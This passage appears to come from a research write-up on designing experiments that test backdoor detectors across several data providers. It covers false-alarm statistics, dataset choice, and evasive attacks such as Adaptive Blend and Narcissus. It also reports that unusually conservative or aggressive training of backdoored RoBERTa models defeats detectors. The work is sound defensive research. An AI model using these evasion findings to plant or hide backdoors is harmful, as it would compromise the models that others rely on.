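| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
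| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The same limits apply to missed backdoors. A detector that catches 20 out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of similar ones.

Comparing more providers raises the chance of a false alarm. Five honest providers form ten pairs. If each pair has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%, treating the pairs as independent (they aren't quite, because each model belongs to four pairs). An experimenter with more than two providers should therefore simulate whole groups and count how often no one in a group of honest providers is accused.

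A comparison of two detectors should run both on the same models, because then only the models on which they disagree affect the result. If one detector catches 19 of 20 backdoored models and the other catches 16 of those 19 and no others, they disagree on three models. Two equally good detectors that disagree on three models would produce a split this uneven a quarter of the time, so the higher score is very weak evidence that the first detector is better.

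### Which datasets and attacks to use

CIFAR-10 is a sensible first benchmark, but it is not enough on its own. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

They then ran 15 defences themselves against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Many defences that worked on the smaller datasets failed on ImageNet-1K, either because the backdoor remained or because the model became useless. Only MetaSift, which looks for clean records in a poisoned dataset, kept the attack success rate at 1% or less and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, MetaSift left models with an average accuracy of only 12.6% when the data contained no poison.

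The researchers ran every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably understates how well some of them work. But a client may not know how to tune a defence. Without the runs on clean data, a reader could easily blame the attack for the lost accuracy.

Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment, a simple patch attack on CIFAR-100, ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. One run per setting is therefore not enough. Repeating every run is difficult with little hardware, since their 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing. A reasonable compromise is to run the full set of conditions on CIFAR-10, then repeat the most informative ones on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet and on a text dataset.

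For attacks, the review recommends variety over quantity. Five kinds of visible patch are little better than one. The attacks should be hard to find in different ways:

- **In the image.** WaNet's warping is hard to see, but its effect on the network's features is not hidden.
- **In the features.** Adaptive Blend is the reverse: the pattern is visible in the image, but poisoned images don't stand out inside the network. This is the more important test for a detector that uses CKA.
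- **In the labels.** Narcissus leaves the labels correct. When Abad and colleagues tried three detectors that examine finished models, successful Narcissus attacks evaded them, while successful patch attacks didn't.

An attacker who leaves the labels correct can poison only images of the target class, and one class of CIFAR-100 is 1% of the dataset. When labels are spread unevenly across providers, this limit is stricter for some than for others. A provider that holds 30 images of the target class can't poison 250, so the experimenter has to choose a target class that the malicious provider has enough images of.

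A fair test also includes an attacker who knows the defence. About 58% of the defences in the review had faced one.

### How hard the attacker trains

The attacker's training settings can matter as much as the choice of trigger. In the experiments behind *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, the researchers planted three kinds of trigger in RoBERTa models that classify film reviews or hate speech. They trained the models at three intensities:

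| Intensity | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 combinations. In 12 of them, both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. In the most extreme case, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. That detector had learned to recognise backdoors from the parameter statistics of other models, all trained with ordinary settings. Aggressive training moved the parameters far outside the range it had learned.

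Detectors that search for a trigger failed for other reasons. After conservative training, the search can find the right trigger, but its effect is too weak to look suspicious. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, so testing nearby patterns does almost nothing to help locate it. Lie Detector also searches for a trigger, so an experiment with it should include all three training intensities. Conservative training may be the hardest case for it at low overlap, where clean models already differ more and a weak backdoor is easier to overlook.

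These results cover only the backdoored models. A detector that flagged every model would have scored 100%, so anyone who repeats the test should also measure false alarms.

The best training recipe for the honest providers may depend on the method being tested. Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 70 passes through the data, with batches of 512 images and a learning rate that peaked at 0.5. The models averaged 92.3% accuracy, which makes this a good recipe for comparing finished models. It may be a poor one for RTTD, because Jia and colleagues found that honest models drifted too far apart at a learning rate of only 0.1.

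### What the published experiments leave out

The table compares the main published experiments. The community-training study is *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a single adversary controls all the malicious providers, so they count as colluding. The row on groups of contributors describes Qiao and colleagues' experiments, and the row on merging describes Arora and colleagues' main tests.

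| Experiment | Parties | Data each one holds | Overlap in records | Malicious | Collusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie Detector (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | Full dataset | 100% | Pairing not stated | Not tested | 7 backdoors |
| RTTD (Jia and colleagues), main test | 16 | Full dataset | 100% | 8 | No | 8 backdoors |
| Community training (Seddik and colleagues) | 100 | Access to one common dataset | 100% | 50 in the main test | Yes | 1 patch |
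| Merging | 6 | Full dataset, with each attacker's own poison | 100% | 5 | No | 5 text backdoors |
| Groups of contributors | 12 | Own records | None between contributors, up to 50% between models | 1 to 3 | Yes | Backdoor |
| UTrace (Rose and colleagues) | 10, sometimes 20 | Own records | None | 1 to 4 of 10, 8 of 20 | Yes | 10, of several kinds |
| FoolsGold's grid (Fung and colleagues) | 15 | Own records | Not varied (the grid varies the classes) | 5 | Yes | Wrong labels |
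| Overlap study (Li and colleagues) | 2 | Equal-sized datasets | 0% to 100% | None | None | None |

Most of the experiments have either full overlap or none. Li and colleagues varied the overlap but didn't poison any data. Qiao and colleagues come closest to testing poisoning with partial overlap, because a poisoned record in their experiments reached several models with partly different data. But the client designed that overlap and knew exactly which models each contributor could affect, as is also the case with the subsets in Finite Aggregation.

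Several combinations are missing from all of these experiments:

- **Partial overlap and a comparison of models.** Nobody has measured how often Lie Detector or RTTD would flag an honest provider just because its data differ from the others'.
- **Partial overlap and collusion.** Malicious providers could put a common trigger in their private records while the honest ones share most of theirs, or the other way round.
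- **One specialised provider among several similar ones.** This combines uneven labels with uneven overlap, and it's where an honest provider seems most likely to look guilty.
- **Tracing a record with several holders.** Rose and colleagues tested UTrace only on owners with separate records.
- **The same poison at honest providers whose data otherwise differ.** No provider is malicious here, so the usual measure, the share of malicious providers that a method catches, doesn't even apply.

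The last of these is probably the best to run first, because it needs only two providers and the experimenter can compare it directly with a run that puts the same poison in one provider's private records. If the detection rate falls when the poison moves from private to shared records, the experimenter can then run the detector once without its similarity score and once without its trigger search to find out which is responsible.
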